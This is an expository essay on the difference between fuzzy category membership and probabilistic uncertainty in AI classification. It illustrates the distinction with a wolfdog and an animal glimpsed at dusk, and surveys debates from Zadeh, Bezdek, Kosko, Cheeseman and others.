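# Fuzzy categories and uncertainty as two sources of imprecision in AI classification

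## How an animal can be hard to classify

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories. An image classifier gives a photograph a class score for each of its categories, a number from 0 to 1 that people usually read as how strongly the program leans towards that category. A score in the middle is harder to interpret than one near 0 or 1, because at least two quite different situations can produce it.

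A classifier can return 0.5 for "dog" on two photographs for different reasons. The first shows a first-generation wolfdog in full daylight. Its breeder has papers showing that one parent was a dog and the other a wolf, so there is nothing left to find out about what the animal is. The second shows an ordinary dog at the edge of a field at dusk, but the camera has captured little more than a dark, four-legged outline that could also be a wolf or a large fox.

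A program can give the same score to a wolfdog and to a dim outline of an animal even when it is working correctly. Suppose the people who labelled the training photographs wrote "dog" under about half of the wolfdogs. A program that fits those labels well will give the next wolfdog a score near 0.5. If about half of the dim outlines of a certain shape in the training set were dogs, the program will also give the next such outline a score near 0.5. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the animal is a borderline case or the photograph shows too little to identify it.

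A wolfdog is hard to classify because "dog" is a fuzzy category, meaning that it has no sharp boundary and an animal can partly belong to it. Uncertainty can also make classification hard. When an animal is seen at dusk, one category applies to it, but the program cannot determine which.

### Two functions with values between 0 and 1

The mathematics for fuzzy categories goes back to *Fuzzy Sets*, by the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh (1965). Zadeh started by observing that most classes of physical things have no precise criteria of membership. He defined a fuzzy set A in a collection of things X as a function f that gives each thing x in X a number f(x) between 0 and 1, the degree of membership of x in A. An ordinary set is the special case in which f takes only the values 0 and 1.

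Zadeh's example is the class of numbers "much greater than 1". He gives 5 a degree of membership of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1. He calls such an assignment precise but subjective. Someone could dispute any of these values, but the 0.2 does not come from ignorance about the number 10. For the category "dog", the degrees might be 1 for a Labrador, 0.5 for a wolfdog and 0 for a wolf.

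The wolfdog's 0.5 is probably best read as "about halfway", not as a measurement that could have come out at 0.48. Unlike "much greater than 1", which runs along a single scale, "dog" depends on ancestry, build, behaviour and more. For categories with many features, Dubois, Esteva and colleagues prefer a handful of intermediate grades. In *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, they discuss the category "bird", of which a robin is a better example than a penguin, and see little sense in building a numerical scale of "birdiness".

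Assigning probabilities starts with a list of possible states. *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (Merten, Wever and colleagues, 2021) sets out the assumptions behind this list. The states exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so exactly one of them is true. Each state gets a probability from 0 to 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. The probability that one of two states is true is the sum of their probabilities. For the animal at dusk, the list might be dog, wolf and fox, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the probability that it is a dog or a wolf 0.8. A probability is called a credence when it expresses how strongly a person or system believes a statement.

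A fuzzy set's membership function gives each animal a degree of membership in a single category, and these degrees need not add up to any particular total. A probability function of the kind just described covers the possible categories for a single animal, and its values must add up to 1. Zadeh grants that a membership function can look like a probability function, but he calls the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical". The imprecision he had in mind comes from the lack of sharp criteria, not from random variables. He seems to have felt the need to say so rather late, since *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1964), a report version from November of that year, has the same definition but neither remark.

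### What complete knowledge would change

We can tell the two photographs apart by asking whether knowing everything about the animal, including its genome, parents, life history and appearance, would move the number for "dog" to 0 or 1.

More information would change the number for the animal at dusk. If someone walks across the field with a torch and finds a dog, the 0.5 becomes 1. The number for the wolfdog stays the same, because we already knew everything relevant about the animal. Merten and colleagues make the same distinction formally. In a probability model, the true state is unknown, but every statement about it is either true or false. With a fuzzy set, the true state can be known precisely, and the statement "this belongs to the set" is still true only to a degree.

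Philosophers call something a borderline case when a category neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. A relative case can't be settled by some given means but could be settled by another, and most unanswerable questions are of this kind. No inquiry could settle an absolute case. One of the encyclopedia's examples is whether a two-headed man who loses one head has been decapitated, which an autopsy couldn't determine. The animal at dusk is borderline relative to the photograph, while the wolfdog seems to be an absolute case.

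The test sorts cases reliably by whether more knowledge of the animal would settle them, but it doesn't explain the 0.5 that remains for the wolfdog. That 0.5 looks like the result of a fuzzy category, but it could also come from uncertainty about the word "dog". A philosopher who believes that "dog" has an exact cut-off nobody has located can agree that every fact about the wolfdog is known and still say that one fact is missing, namely where the cut-off lies.

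### Vagueness, ambiguity and the two uncertainties of machine learning

Four more terms turn up in discussions of such cases, and writers do not always keep them apart.

A word or concept is *vague* when it has borderline cases and no clear cut-off. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Some people clearly are bald and some clearly are not, but neither the concept nor the way people use it fixes a number of hairs at which baldness begins. "Dog" is vague in the same way, since no usage fixes the share of wolf ancestry at which an animal stops being a dog. Calling a word vague is a weaker claim than calling it fuzzy because, as Dubois and colleagues point out, a word can have borderline cases without having intermediate degrees of membership. People who accept that the wolfdog shows "dog" to be vague often reject the further claim that the wolfdog is a dog *to degree 0.5*.

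A word is *ambiguous* when it has several distinct meanings. Breeders use "dog" for the species and also for the male, so a bitch is a dog to the vet but not on a show entry form that separates dogs from bitches. Learning more about the animal doesn't settle which sense is meant, but asking the speaker does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, a one-to-many relation. On that reading, "dog" would have many slightly different meanings, some of which include the wolfdog. This view has some merit, but the two cases differ in conversation. The breeder knows whether she meant the species or the male, but she may have no answer if asked whether she meant a sense that includes first-generation wolfdogs.

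Machine learning researchers distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which more training data would not remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge and which more training data could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Even the best possible model can give only probabilities for whether the next toss will be heads or tails. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty.

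If a classifier's only input is height at the shoulder, and half of all animals that stand 70 centimetres tall are dogs, then 0.5 is the correct probability that an animal of that height is a dog. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more measurements of height will not reduce it. A good image classifier might also return 0.5 for a hairless dog if its training data included no hairless breeds. That uncertainty is epistemic, because a few hundred labelled photographs of the breed would probably remove it.

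The uncertainty about the dusk photograph is aleatoric under the definition, because a model trained on endless dusk photographs would still return 0.5 for this outline. "Epistemic" may seem the more natural label, since in everyday terms this is a case of not knowing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that "reducible" seems clear at first but becomes blurry on a closer look. They draw two classes that overlap when the learner has one feature and separate completely when it gets a second. The uncertainty was therefore irreducible only while the problem stayed the same. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties together, also concedes that extra measurements can reduce the supposedly irreducible part.

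*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a theorem about this difficulty. In its construction, a hidden fact with two equally likely values completely determines the answer, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. But data of the kind the system meets in use carry no information about the fact. However much of that data there is, the uncertainty stays at log 2, the same as for a fair coin toss, while a single observation obtained in a different way brings it to zero. Two common definitions of "epistemic" therefore give opposite results. All of the log 2 is epistemic if the term means the information that the hidden fact and the answer share, but none of it is if the term means uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The paper concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of gathering observations. The animal at dusk is much the same,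 since more photographs taken at dusk would not help to classify it but a single look by torchlight would be enough.

Researchers also disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is large. *Position* (2025), a critical review written with language-model agents in mind, considers a learner that has narrowed its candidate models down to two that contradict each other with full certainty. For example, one model might assign a probability of 1 to the animal being a dog, and the other a probability of 0. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain, since the learner has ruled out nearly all of them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because of contradictions like this.

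*JUCAL* counts label noise and class overlap as aleatoric uncertainty. The wolfdog also falls under this heading, because if half of the labellers call wolfdogs "dog", adding more photographs labelled by the same people will leave the proportion at one half. The standard vocabulary of machine learning therefore groups the wolfdog with the dusk photograph and has no separate word for the fuzzy case. The complete-knowledge test separates the two. It groups the dusk photograph with the hairless dog and the animal known only by its height, because a closer look at the animal would settle each of those cases but not the wolfdog.

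### Three places for fuzziness, one of them mistaken

Uncertainty and fuzziness are easy to confuse, even for someone trying not to. In an online discussion of AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's distinction between them, one commenter proposed fuzzy sets as the right formalism for deciding whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and said fuzziness arises in three places.

An animal can be hard to classify for three reasons. First, the animal itself may be a mixture. A bio-engineered cat-dog, which is possible in theory, would belong partly to each category, perhaps in proportion to its genetic resemblance to each parent. Second, the picture may be ambiguous. There are far fewer possible pictures at a given resolution than possible scenes, so many scenes produce the same pixels. For example, 70% of the plausible scenes behind a blurred picture might contain a cat and 30% a dog, and the comment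 concludes from this that the picture has a fuzzy membership. Third, people made the categories for their own purposes, and a category may not match any real division, as the long argument over what counts as a planet suggests.

The second place on the list does not belong there, because it involves ordinary uncertainty. The 70% is a share of possible scenes, only one of which took place. Learning what was in front of the camera would change the number to 0 or 1, and the comment's own percentages are probabilities. Whether something is a picture of a cat depends on what the camera was pointing at, which the pixels don't fully record. This answers the objection that the thing being classified is the picture, and that the 70% remains even though every pixel is known. The comment calls this fuzziness irresolvable, which is true for someone who has only the picture.

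Yet the thread explicitly took "fuzzy" in its technical sense, in contrast to probability, and another participant agreed with the whole list. Dubois and colleagues say that confusing degrees of truth with degrees of uncertainty is typical of the field. They separate six causes of borderline cases, including gradual categories (the wolfdog) and incomplete information about the object (the animal at dusk). Zadeh's opening example may involve the same confusion. He says that starfish and bacteria have an ambiguous status in the class of animals, but zoologists count starfish as animals and exclude bacteria, so a reader who hesitates over a starfish may just not know how zoologists classify it.

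Data annotators also face this problem. Merten and colleagues worked with annotators who assigned grammatical categories to legal and medical texts in Middle Low German, where some expressions were changing category. The phrase *de wile*, "the while", was turning from a noun phrase into a conjunction meaning "as long as", and in places it has properties of both, much as a wolfdog has properties of both wolf and dog. The annotators could mark one category as completely plausible and a second as not implausible. Such a mark does not show whether both categories apply in part or whether only one does and the annotator could not tell which, so Merten and colleagues recommend asking for one extra bit of information to distinguish the two cases. Annotators cannot always provide it, because they sometimes could not tell whether the text was ambiguous or they lacked the knowledge to classify it.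 When in doubt, they far more often attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

An animal seen at dusk may have a 0.5 probability of being a dog because the observer can't see it clearly. A wolfdog seen in daylight, with papers recording its ancestry, may also get a 0.5, but as its degree of membership in the category "dog". Views differ on whether this second number is a probability too. On one view, degree of membership is a separate quantity, and calling it a probability mistakes what it measures. On a second view, it is the probability of some event, such as the next competent speaker calling the animal a dog, or the animal falling on the dog side of a cut-off that nobody has located. A third view keeps degrees of membership and probabilities separate but combines them in one calculation, which is needed for a photograph of a wolfdog at dusk because the animal is both a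 borderline case and hard to see.

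## The view that degree of membership and probability are different quantities

Zadeh spent decades defending his early remark that fuzzy sets are not a statistical idea. He thought probability and degree of membership measure different things, so a full description of one animal might need both. James Bezdek and Bart Kosko argued for a similar separation in the early 1990s. A simple way to argue for it is to find something that has both a probability and a degree of membership and show that the two numbers differ.

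### Five people in a small car

Zadeh (1977), in *Theory of Fuzzy Sets*, gives each number of passengers in a Pinto, a small Ford of the time, one figure for how easily that many people fit and another for the probability that the car will carry that many. Five passengers get 0.7 for ease and 0 for probability because they can squeeze in, but in his example the car never carries that many.

A year later, Zadeh (1978) made the same point in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, using the example of how many eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast.

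| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans can eat four eggs with no trouble, yet the probability that he does is 0. The ease figures add up to 6, whereas probabilities must add up to 1. Zadeh sees only a loose connection between ease and probability, because whatever is impossible is also improbable, but something perfectly easy may never happen.

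The row for ease is the membership function of a fuzzy category, roughly "numbers of eggs that Hans can manage". Seven belongs to this category to degree 0.4, which doesn't measure uncertainty about the number seven. Zadeh then uses the same kind of function for cases where someone lacks information. If all we hear about John is that he is young, we don't know his age. Zadeh gives the age of 28 a degree of about 0.7 in the category "young", and he also takes 0.7 as the degree to which it is *possible* that John is 28. This use concerns what a listener can't rule out, so it fits the animal at dusk better than the wolfdog.

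The car example is compatible with the view that all these numbers are probabilities. The 0.7 could be the probability that five people would fit if they tried, and the 0 could be the probability that five people will ride in the car. These are probabilities of different things, so they can have different values. Zadeh could answer that even if we know the car and the five people exactly, and know that they fit, we may still want a number for how tight the squeeze is. That seems right, but tightness is a physical quantity, which one could measure in centimetres of elbow room. Similarly, a battery can be 70% full, and that figure isn't a probability. The wolfdog case requires an example in which the number describes the degree to which a word applies to a thing.

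### Bezdek's two bottles

*Fuzzy Models* (Bezdek, 1993), the editorial that opened the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*, gives an example. A traveller who has spent a week in the desert without a drink finds two bottles and must choose one to drink from. The label on bottle A gives the degree to which the liquid belongs to the category of drinkable liquids as 0.91. The label on bottle B gives the probability that the liquid is drinkable as 0.91.

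Bezdek expects people who know the basic ideas of fuzzy sets to choose bottle A, whose label gives a 0.91 degree of membership in the set of drinkable liquids, over bottle B, whose label gives a 0.91 probability of being drinkable. The liquid in A is fairly similar to pure water. It might be swamp water, but it can't be hydrochloric acid, which would have a degree close to 0. About 91 of every 100 bottles labeled like B would be drinkable, and the other nine could kill the drinker.

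Suppose she now learns that A holds beer and B holds hydrochloric acid. The number for A stays at 0.91, because finding out doesn't change how drinkable beer is, but the number for B drops to 0. If B had held water, its number would have risen to 1. The same thing happens with the two photographs when someone walks across the field with a torch, but the bottle example also includes a decision that depends on the difference.

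Bezdek also changes both labels to 0.5. He thinks many people would then switch to B, because an even chance of a proper drink is better than a liquid that is probably unfit to drink, although this depends on how one defines the membership function. If the two labels gave the same information, a traveller would have no reason to prefer either bottle, whether both numbers were 0.91 or 0.5.

Her preference for A depends on what the bad bottles contain. If the other nine bottles in every 100 held nothing worse than swamp water, B would look much better, and a thirsty person might well take it. People also choose differently between two gambles with equal chances of winning but unequal losses, so her choice alone is weak evidence that membership and probability are different quantities. What happens when she learns the contents is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the stakes.

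Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, replied that one can use probability in a way much closer to Bezdek's use of membership, which weakens the case for membership. Suppose, for example, that the label on A gives the probability that a randomly chosen traveller, told exactly what is in the bottle, would call it drinkable. That number could also be 0.91, and it would stay the same when someone opened the bottle. The bottle example therefore rules out reading A's 0.91 as a probability about the contents, but not as a probability about how people use the word "drinkable".

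### Kosko's half-truths

Kosko (1990) would reject a reading that depends on what people say. *Introduction to Fuzzy Set Theory* treats fuzziness as the degree to which something occurs, and Kosko remarks that his argument about heaps would still hold in a universe with no one to have doubts. On this account, the wolfdog is half a dog even if nobody has ever tried to classify it.

Kosko begins with logical paradoxes, such as a bumper sticker that reads "Don't trust me". If we trust the driver, we follow the instruction and don't trust him. If we don't trust him, we are doing as he says, so we do trust him. In such cases a statement has the same truth value as its negation. If the statement has truth value t, its negation has truth value 1 − t, so t = 1 − t. Neither 0 nor 1 solves this equation, but 0.5 does, and he concludes that the paradoxes are literally half-truths.

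Kosko treats the paradox of the heap similarly. Taking one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, so by repeating the step we should be able to remove all the sand and still have a heap. Kosko replies that each step is slightly less than completely true and that the shortfalls accumulate. If a thousand steps are each true to degree 0.999 and we multiply the degrees, the conclusion is true only to degree 0.37, approximately. The same reasoning applies to "dog" when a breeder crosses dogs with wolves over many generations, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the first litter that wasn't dogs.

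This is a good account of how a chain of harmless steps can lead to a bad conclusion. The paradoxes are less useful here, since classifying a wolfdog doesn't involve a statement that refers to itself, and solving one equation doesn't show that ordinary words apply by degree. Kosko also calls the shortfall from 1 a "doubt", a term for uncertainty, and then has to add that no one needs to be in doubt.

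His boldest claim is that probability itself comes from fuzzy sets. Suppose that a kennel holds three dogs and a wolf. The set of dogs in the kennel lies wholly inside the set of all the animals there. Kosko asks the reverse question, how far the set of all the animals lies inside the set of dogs, and answers it by dividing the number of animals the two sets share by the number in the kennel:

degree = 3 / 4 = 0.75

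This is also the probability of getting a dog if we pick an animal at random. He says earlier theorists had to define probability as a frequency or lay down axioms for it, whereas he can derive it from the degree to which one set contains another. But counting gives the right answer only if every animal is equally likely to be picked. If the wolf rarely comes to the gate, we have to give it less weight than the dogs, and those weights are already probabilities, so the derivation seems to assume what it was supposed to produce.

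Kosko distinguishes degree of membership from probability in one important respect. He treats randomness as uncertainty about which of several definite events will occur. For example, which animal comes to the gate is random, but the degree to which it is a dog is not.

### What "Mary is young" leaves out

Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, presented the argument to researchers building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. He complained that probability theory isn't expressive enough. He asked how it would represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", and how anyone could work out the likelihood that Mary is *not very* young from this sentence.

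Ordinary probability theory assigns numbers to events, which are sets of outcomes with sharp boundaries. "Mary is under 30" describes such an event, but "Mary is young" doesn't, because no particular set of ages corresponds to "young". In the sentence "It is very likely that Mary is young", the phrase "very likely" doesn't name a particular probability either. Translating the sentence as "the probability that Mary is under 30 is at least 0.9" changes its meaning. If we know that Mary turned 30 yesterday, the translation is false, while the original is at worst a slight exaggeration. Zadeh treats "young" as a fuzzy category of ages and "likely" as a fuzzy category of probabilities.

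He is right that the translation loses something, but his own version may also lose something, because a membership function for "young" gives every age an exact degree, and the speaker supplied no such degrees. Someone who prefers probability can also avoid the fixed line at 30 by being uncertain where the line is. The sentence about Mary shows that sharp events are not enough to capture ordinary speech, but it doesn't show whether a degree of membership is what's missing.

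Zadeh wanted to keep probability alongside fuzzy set theory. The sentence about Mary needs one measure for how likely and another for how young, and he had already written in 1978 that one variable can have both a possibility distribution and a probability distribution. His 2011 encyclopedia entry, *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, refers readers to a 1995 paper with his position in its title, that the two theories are "complementary rather than competitive". Bezdek likewise calls it a common misunderstanding that fuzzy models were meant to replace probabilistic ones. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) still support the distinction in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, where they write that probability measures uncertainty about facts but can't formalise the imprecision of the concepts we use to describe them.

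### Where the 0.7 comes from

Someone who says that the wolfdog is a dog to degree 0.5, or that a man of 28 is young to degree 0.7, ought to be able to explain the number. Zadeh's 1978 paper gives a formula for "young". The degree is 1 up to the age of 20 and 0 from the age of 40. Between 20 and 30 it falls along a curve,

degree = 1 − 2 × ((age − 20) / 20)²

and a mirror-image curve takes it from 0.5 at the age of 30 down to 0. At 28 the formula gives 0.68, which Zadeh rounds to 0.7. Nothing in the meaning of "young" seems to favour either figure over 0.69. If we moved the whole curve up by one year, so that it started to fall at 21, a man of 28 would be young to degree 0.755.

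Zadeh admits most of this. In 1977 he called the meaning of such numbers "purely subjective" and said that a person who gives five passengers 0.7 for ease may be unable to explain how he arrived at it. He suggested explaining one reference point on the scale and defining the others relative to it. Bezdek proposes three requirements for the category "numbers close to 7". The number 7 should have degree 1, nearer numbers should have higher degrees, and numbers equally far above and below should have equal degrees. Infinitely many shapes meet these requirements, including a staircase and a triangle. He regards this as a weakness but also as a strength, because the modeller can adjust the function to suit the task.

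Shahbazova and co-authors note that most applications use membership functions made of straight lines, which they explain as simple linear interpolation. A person fixes the points that seem certain and joins them up. If we give "dog" the degree 1 for an animal with no wolf ancestry and 0 for a pure wolf, a straight line between them gives a first-generation wolfdog exactly 0.5, without anyone having to look at the animal.

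Schwartz (2025), in *A Concept of Possibility for Real-World Events*, points out that one can find the probability that a newborn child will have autism by taking a sample of children. If one in 50 has it, the answer is 0.02. He knows of no similar procedure for possibility. He considers this an inherent weakness of Zadeh's theory of possibility and suspects that it is why the theory has had few practical uses. Fuzzy sets themselves have had many, and Bezdek mentions thousands of Japanese patents for devices such as washing machines, camcorders and underground train controllers. But a train controller only needs a curve that stops the train smoothly, and engineers can tune the curve until it does. The controller's success is therefore little evidence that any point on the curve measures how far something belongs to a category.

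Credences have a similar problem, up to a point. If the probability for the animal at dusk rests only on a person's impression, nobody can say why it should be 0.5 and not 0.49. But we can check many such judgements together by collecting all the outlines that got 0.5, looking at the animals, and seeing whether about half of them are dogs. We could not check whether 0.5 was the right degree of membership for a thousand wolfdogs by examining them more closely.

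### A sharp line where membership reaches 1

A second difficulty is that a fuzzy set can still have a sharp boundary, between full and partial membership. Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets because categories such as "young" have no sharp boundary, but his formula makes everyone up to the age of 20 young to degree 1 and everyone older young to a lower degree. "Dog" would have such a boundary too, at whatever share of wolf ancestry first brings the degree below 1.

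The problem also arises at degrees below 1. Zadeh's 1977 article defines a "level set" as everything whose degree is at least some chosen number, and he describes it as non-fuzzy. Every exact membership function therefore has sharp lines at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on. His 1965 paper suggests a cruder version, with two sharp boundaries where an ordinary category has one. It lets us choose two cut-offs and say that things above the higher one belong, things below the lower one don't, and things in between have an indeterminate status.

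A defender of fuzzy sets can point out that the exact boundaries hardly matter. At 21 a person is still young to degree 0.995, whereas an ordinary set with its boundary at 20 would have dropped her from 1 to 0. This helps anyone who has to act on the number, but it doesn't answer the philosophical complaint that there seems to be no last day on which a person is completely young. If her membership first falls below 1 on some day, even slightly, then the day before was the last on which she was completely young.

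Another way to avoid a sharp upper boundary is to use a curve that never quite reaches 1. Zadeh's 1977 function for "old" gives 0.5 at age 55 and 0.8 at 60, and at its highest it is only "effectively unity". On such a curve, nobody is fully old, however long they live. The function also still has a sharp lower boundary, because it is 0 up to age 50 and positive after that.

### Scales that only rank, and intervals of degrees

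The best reply to "why not 0.69?" is to rank examples without assigning them numbers. A footnote in *Fuzzy Sets* already allows this, since degrees can be points in any partially ordered set, where some pairs may have no ranking. A Labrador ranks above a wolfdog as an example of a dog, and a wolfdog ranks above a wolf. But if one wolfdog looks like a dog and another has a dog's temperament, there may be no ranking between them.

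Gödel–Dummett logic is a formal system for reasoning with such a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2016) calls it a logic of comparative truth, in which the truth of a complex statement depends only on the order of the values of its parts. Replacing 0.70 with 0.69 therefore changes nothing unless some other value lies between them. Otherwise, neither figure is more accurate than the other.

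This answers the objection, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart its members are. It can place the wolfdog between the Labrador and the wolf, but not halfway between them. Bezdek's traveller could no longer decide between the bottles, because she would know that A is worse than water without knowing how much worse. A ranking also still has a line at the top. If Labradors and poodles share first place, some animals share it with them and others don't, and we can ask where that line falls.

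Intervals keep the numbers but make them less exact. The wolfdog might get the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of 0.5, but starting it at 0.4 rather than 0.41 is still arbitrary. Zadeh's 1977 article lets the degree itself be fuzzy. The number 10 might belong to the small integers to a degree that is "low", where "low" is a fuzzy category of degrees. But his definition of "low" is another exact curve, which reaches 0 at 0.5. He allows the degrees on that curve to be fuzzy in turn, and so on without end. Each step makes the arbitrary choices matter less in practice but doesn't remove them.

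The meaning of the interval is also unclear. *Thick sets, multiple-valued mappings, and possibility* counts interval-valued fuzzy sets among the "ill-known sets", for which we have a lower and an upper bound and are uncertain about what lies between. On that reading, the wolfdog has one true degree but we don't know which, so uncertainty returns to a case that was supposed to be free of it. Anyone who accepts a true but unknown degree will also find it hard to explain why a true but unknown cut-off for "dog" would be strange. A defender of degrees would do better to say that every value in the interval is acceptable and none is the true one.

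### Degrees from votes and bets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to give degrees of truth a source that other people could check. In one, a statement's degree of truth is the share of voters who accept it. If half of a panel of breeders accept "this wolfdog is a dog", the degree is 0.5. On its own, this method just produces probabilities, so Jonathan Lawry, who worked out the details in 1998, gives each voter a fixed level of scepticism to recover the usual fuzzy rules for "and", "or" and "not".

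The other comes from Robin Giles, who in 1974 described a two-player game. The players break complicated statements down into simple ones, each with an experiment that may succeed or fail and may give different results when repeated. A player who has asserted a simple statement pays 1 unit if its experiment fails. For the wolfdog, the experiment might be to ask the next breeder who walks past. If breeders say "dog" half the time, a player who asserts that the animal is a dog pays half a unit on average, and that expected payment determines the degree of truth.

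Both proposals derive the number from a frequency or a probability, which is awkward for the view. If the modeller simply chooses the wolfdog's 0.5, the number is certainly different from a probability, but it measures little. If we tie it to votes or experiments, other people can check it, but it then looks like the probability of a different event. Bezdek's observation holds either way, since examining the wolfdog further won't move its number to 0 or 1. The stronger claim, that the number is a separate kind of quantity, requires a way of measuring degrees without counting how often something happens, and neither votes nor bets provide one.

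The alternative is to interpret the membership function as a conditional probability. V. J. Loginov proposed this in 1966, a year after *Fuzzy Sets*, according to Zadeh's 2011 entry. The wolfdog's 0.5 could then be the probability that a speaker will say "dog", given that she is looking at this animal.

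## The view that probability is enough

In the 1980s, researchers who built expert systems argued about how a program should represent imprecise knowledge, and some defended a version of Loginov's idea. They held that the wolfdog's 0.5 is a probability, just like the 0.5 for the animal at dusk, so a separate theory of degrees is unnecessary. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, challenged fuzzy logic and other alternatives by claiming that probability can do anything they can do, and do it better. He worked through examples to support the claim.

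Someone can agree with Lindley that probability is the right way to describe uncertainty and still say that it does not apply to the wolfdog, because we already know the animal's ancestry, build and behaviour. A defender of probability therefore has to find something a person could still be unsure of after learning every fact about the animal.

### Uncertainty about what a word means

In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman defined vagueness as "uncertainty about meaning" and proposed to represent it by assigning probabilities to a word's possible meanings.

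*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 1988) is a partial reply to him, but it accepts the definition and derives a membership function from it. "Young" might mean any of several age ranges, each with some probability. The degree to which a person is young is the total probability of the ranges that include her age. Suppose the upper limit of "young" is 25 with probability 0.3, 30 with probability 0.5 and 35 with probability 0.2. A 28-year-old counts as young if the limit is 30 or 35, so her degree is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, the figure Zadeh got from his curve. A 24-year-old gets 1, and a 33-year-old gets 0.2. Whenever each range lies inside the next, as these do, the result is exactly a fuzzy set in Zadeh's sense.

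Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) traces the appeal of fuzzy sets to the belief that every probability is a frequency. A category's vague boundary has no obvious frequency, so Zadeh invented something else to describe it. If a probability is instead a degree of belief, we can assign one to "this wolfdog is a dog".

Cheeseman also relied on a theorem by Richard Cox, who set conditions that any measure of a statement's plausibility must meet. For example, a statement must become less plausible when its negation becomes more plausible. Cox concluded that any measure that meets these conditions must follow the laws of probability. Dubois and Prade reject some of the conditions because they want to allow for ignorance, where we have no support for either a statement or its negation. Even if we accept all the conditions, the theorem applies only to degrees of plausibility, and Kosko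 would deny that the wolfdog's 0.5 is a degree of plausibility.

A person who uses only probabilities can give both photographs a 0.5 and still tell the two cases apart by how far they expect more evidence to move each number. One of Cheeseman's examples is a black box that is about to print a string of digits. We give the first digit a probability of 0.1 of being a 7. After 10,000 digits, with each numeral equally common and no apparent pattern, we still give the next digit a probability of 0.1, but we expect more digits to move that number much less. Cheeseman measures this by a standard deviation around the probability, which starts out large and shrinks to about 0.003. In the same way, we expect a torch to move the 0.5 for the animal at dusk to 0 or 1, but we don't expect another look at the wolfdog to move its 0.5 at all.

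### An unknown cut-off for "dog"

The threshold model is a simple way to apply Cheeseman's definition to the wolfdog. It treats "dog" as a category with a sharp cut-off in an unknown place. An animal counts as a dog if its share of dog ancestry reaches the cut-off. Suppose our beliefs about the cut-off follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that an animal with share s is a dog is then the probability that the cut-off lies at or below s:

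P(dog given s) = P(cut-off ≤ s) = Φ((s − 0.5) / 0.1)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. A share of 0.4 lies one standard deviation below the mean, which gives a probability of 0.16. The table compares these probabilities with degrees of membership from a curve built like Zadeh's for "young", but rising from 0 at a share of 0.3 to 1 at a share of 0.7.

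| Share of dog ancestry | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog" in the threshold model | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Degree on a curve like Zadeh's | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 |

Both curves are S-shaped and never differ by more than 0.04. Nobody could tell from a list of such numbers whether the writer was thinking of degrees or an unknown cut-off.

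Dubois and Prade object that the probability of "young", given a person's age, can't be 0.7. Probability theory applies to events with sharp boundaries, so "young" has to be a definite set of ages. Once we know the age, it's either in the set or not, so the probability is either 0 or 1. This is correct if the age is the only unknown. The threshold model adds a second unknown, the cut-off, and "the cut-off is at or below 0.5" is an ordinary event whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The objection does show that the cut-off is indispensable, because anyone who assigns a probability to "dog" given all the facts has to say what is still unknown.

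The threshold model also accounts for the paradox of the heap. Suppose a line of animals whose share of dog ancestry falls from 1 to 0 in a thousand steps of 0.001. For each pair of neighbours, someone claims that if the first is a dog, so is the second. The claim is false only if the cut-off lies between the two, and the probability of that is never above 0.004. Each claim is therefore at least 99.6% probable, which explains why people accept them one at a time. Yet it is practically certain that one of the thousand is false. On Kosko's account, the claims are slightly untrue and the shortfalls accumulate, whereas on the threshold model all but one are completely true and we don't know which one is false.

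The choice of 0.5 and 0.1 is about as hard to justify as Zadeh's choice of 20 and 40 for "young". With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the shares of 0.4 and 0.6 would get probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69. The model avoids a sharp line at the top because its curve, like Zadeh's for "old", never quite reaches 1. But this means that even a pure Labrador has about one chance in 3.5 million of not being a dog.

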